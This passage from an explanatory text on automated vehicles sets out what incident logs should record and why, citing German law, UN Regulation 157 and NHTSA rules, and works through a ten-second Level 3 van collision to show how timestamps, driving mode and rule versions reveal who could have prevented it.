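| Sensor inputs | Was the person visible? |
| Model outputs and monitor verdicts | Was there an alarm, and what followed it? |
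| Driving mode | Was the operator allowed to look away? |
| Requests to the operator, with the times of sending and display | How long did the operator have? |
| The operator's replies and actions, with times | What did the operator do, and when? |
| Every change in who controls the steering and brakes | Who had control, and for how long? |

German law already requires much of this for driverless vehicles. Owners must store data such as the software version, network delay and commands sent to the vehicle from outside, for instance when the supervisor intervenes and after crashes and near misses.

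The European draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers events that help to analyse hazardous situations and events that may indicate a substantial modification of the system. It also sets requirements for storing and protecting the logs.

UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to record events such as takeover requests, but it allows timestamps to be off by up to a second. Although the record must keep events in order, a one-second error at 20 m/s corresponds to 20 metres of travel. If the operator is remote, the clocks in the van and the control room must also be synchronised, or the records could show an answer arriving before the question.

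The record must also cover enough time before an incident. Event data recorders in US cars have traditionally kept five seconds of data from before a crash. In 2024, NHTSA decided to lengthen this to 20 seconds in future cars. A fleet can record continuously, overwrite old data, and automatically save the last minute when a van brakes hard, requests help or hits something.

### Ten seconds in the van

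Suppose a Level 3 version of the van is travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road. Its operator is reading, which the rules allow. A man is kneeling in the lane 191 metres ahead, repairing his bicycle. As in the first example, the van can stop in 25 metres by braking at 8 m/s². This example ignores small delays in the brakes.

| Time | Distance left | Log entry | Who could still prevent the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
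| 0.0 s | 191 m | Automated mode, model 4.2, rules 17. The detector's list is empty | The van, or an operator who happened to look up |
| 4.0 s | 111 m | The monitor finds a lidar echo that nothing on the list explains | The van, or most operators if it alerted them now |
| 7.0 s | 51 m | The monitor confirms the object. The van requests a takeover but does not brake | The van, or an exceptionally fast operator |
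| 8.3 s | 25 m | No braking command | The van or the operator, but only by braking fully at this instant |
| 8.5 s | 21 m | The operator brakes fully and now has control | Nobody |
| 10.0 s | 0 m | Impact at 8 m/s, with the operator in control | Nobody |

The operator in this log had 1.3 seconds between the takeover request and the last moment to brake. Under the distribution of takeover times used earlier, only about one operator in ten is that fast. She took 1.5 seconds, faster than about 85 per cent of operators. A summary saying only that she was in control at the time of the crash and braked too late would be true but misleading.

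If the van had alerted her at the first echo, she would have had 4.3 seconds, which is enough for about 86 per cent of operators. At 4.0 seconds, the van itself could have stopped with 86 metres to spare, and it could still have stopped after it sent the request.

Investigators can also use the version number to examine decisions made before the trip. Suppose version 16 of the rules made the van brake once an echo had lasted half a second. To reduce false alarms, the manufacturer changed the rules in version 17 so that the van waited three seconds and then requested a takeover instead of braking. Under the old rules, the van would have started braking at 4.5 seconds, with 101 metres left. The people who approved version 17 could therefore have prevented the collision before the trip began. Investigators should ask them what evidence they had that operators could respond in time.

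A less detailed log would hide most of this. If it kept only the last five seconds, it would start at 5.0 seconds and leave out the first echo. If it recorded timestamps in whole seconds, nobody could tell whether the operator braked before or after the last chance at 8.3 seconds. If it left out the rule version, it would not show the manufacturer's decision.

Responsibility depends on the driving mode as much as on the times. If the van had been a Level 2 vehicle, the operator would have had to watch the road from the start. An attentive driver with a one-second reaction time could have seen the man and avoided him by responding at any time up to 7.3 seconds, so the operator would share the blame. In Level 3 mode she was entitled to read, and under the British rules she would have been immune at least until the takeover period ended.
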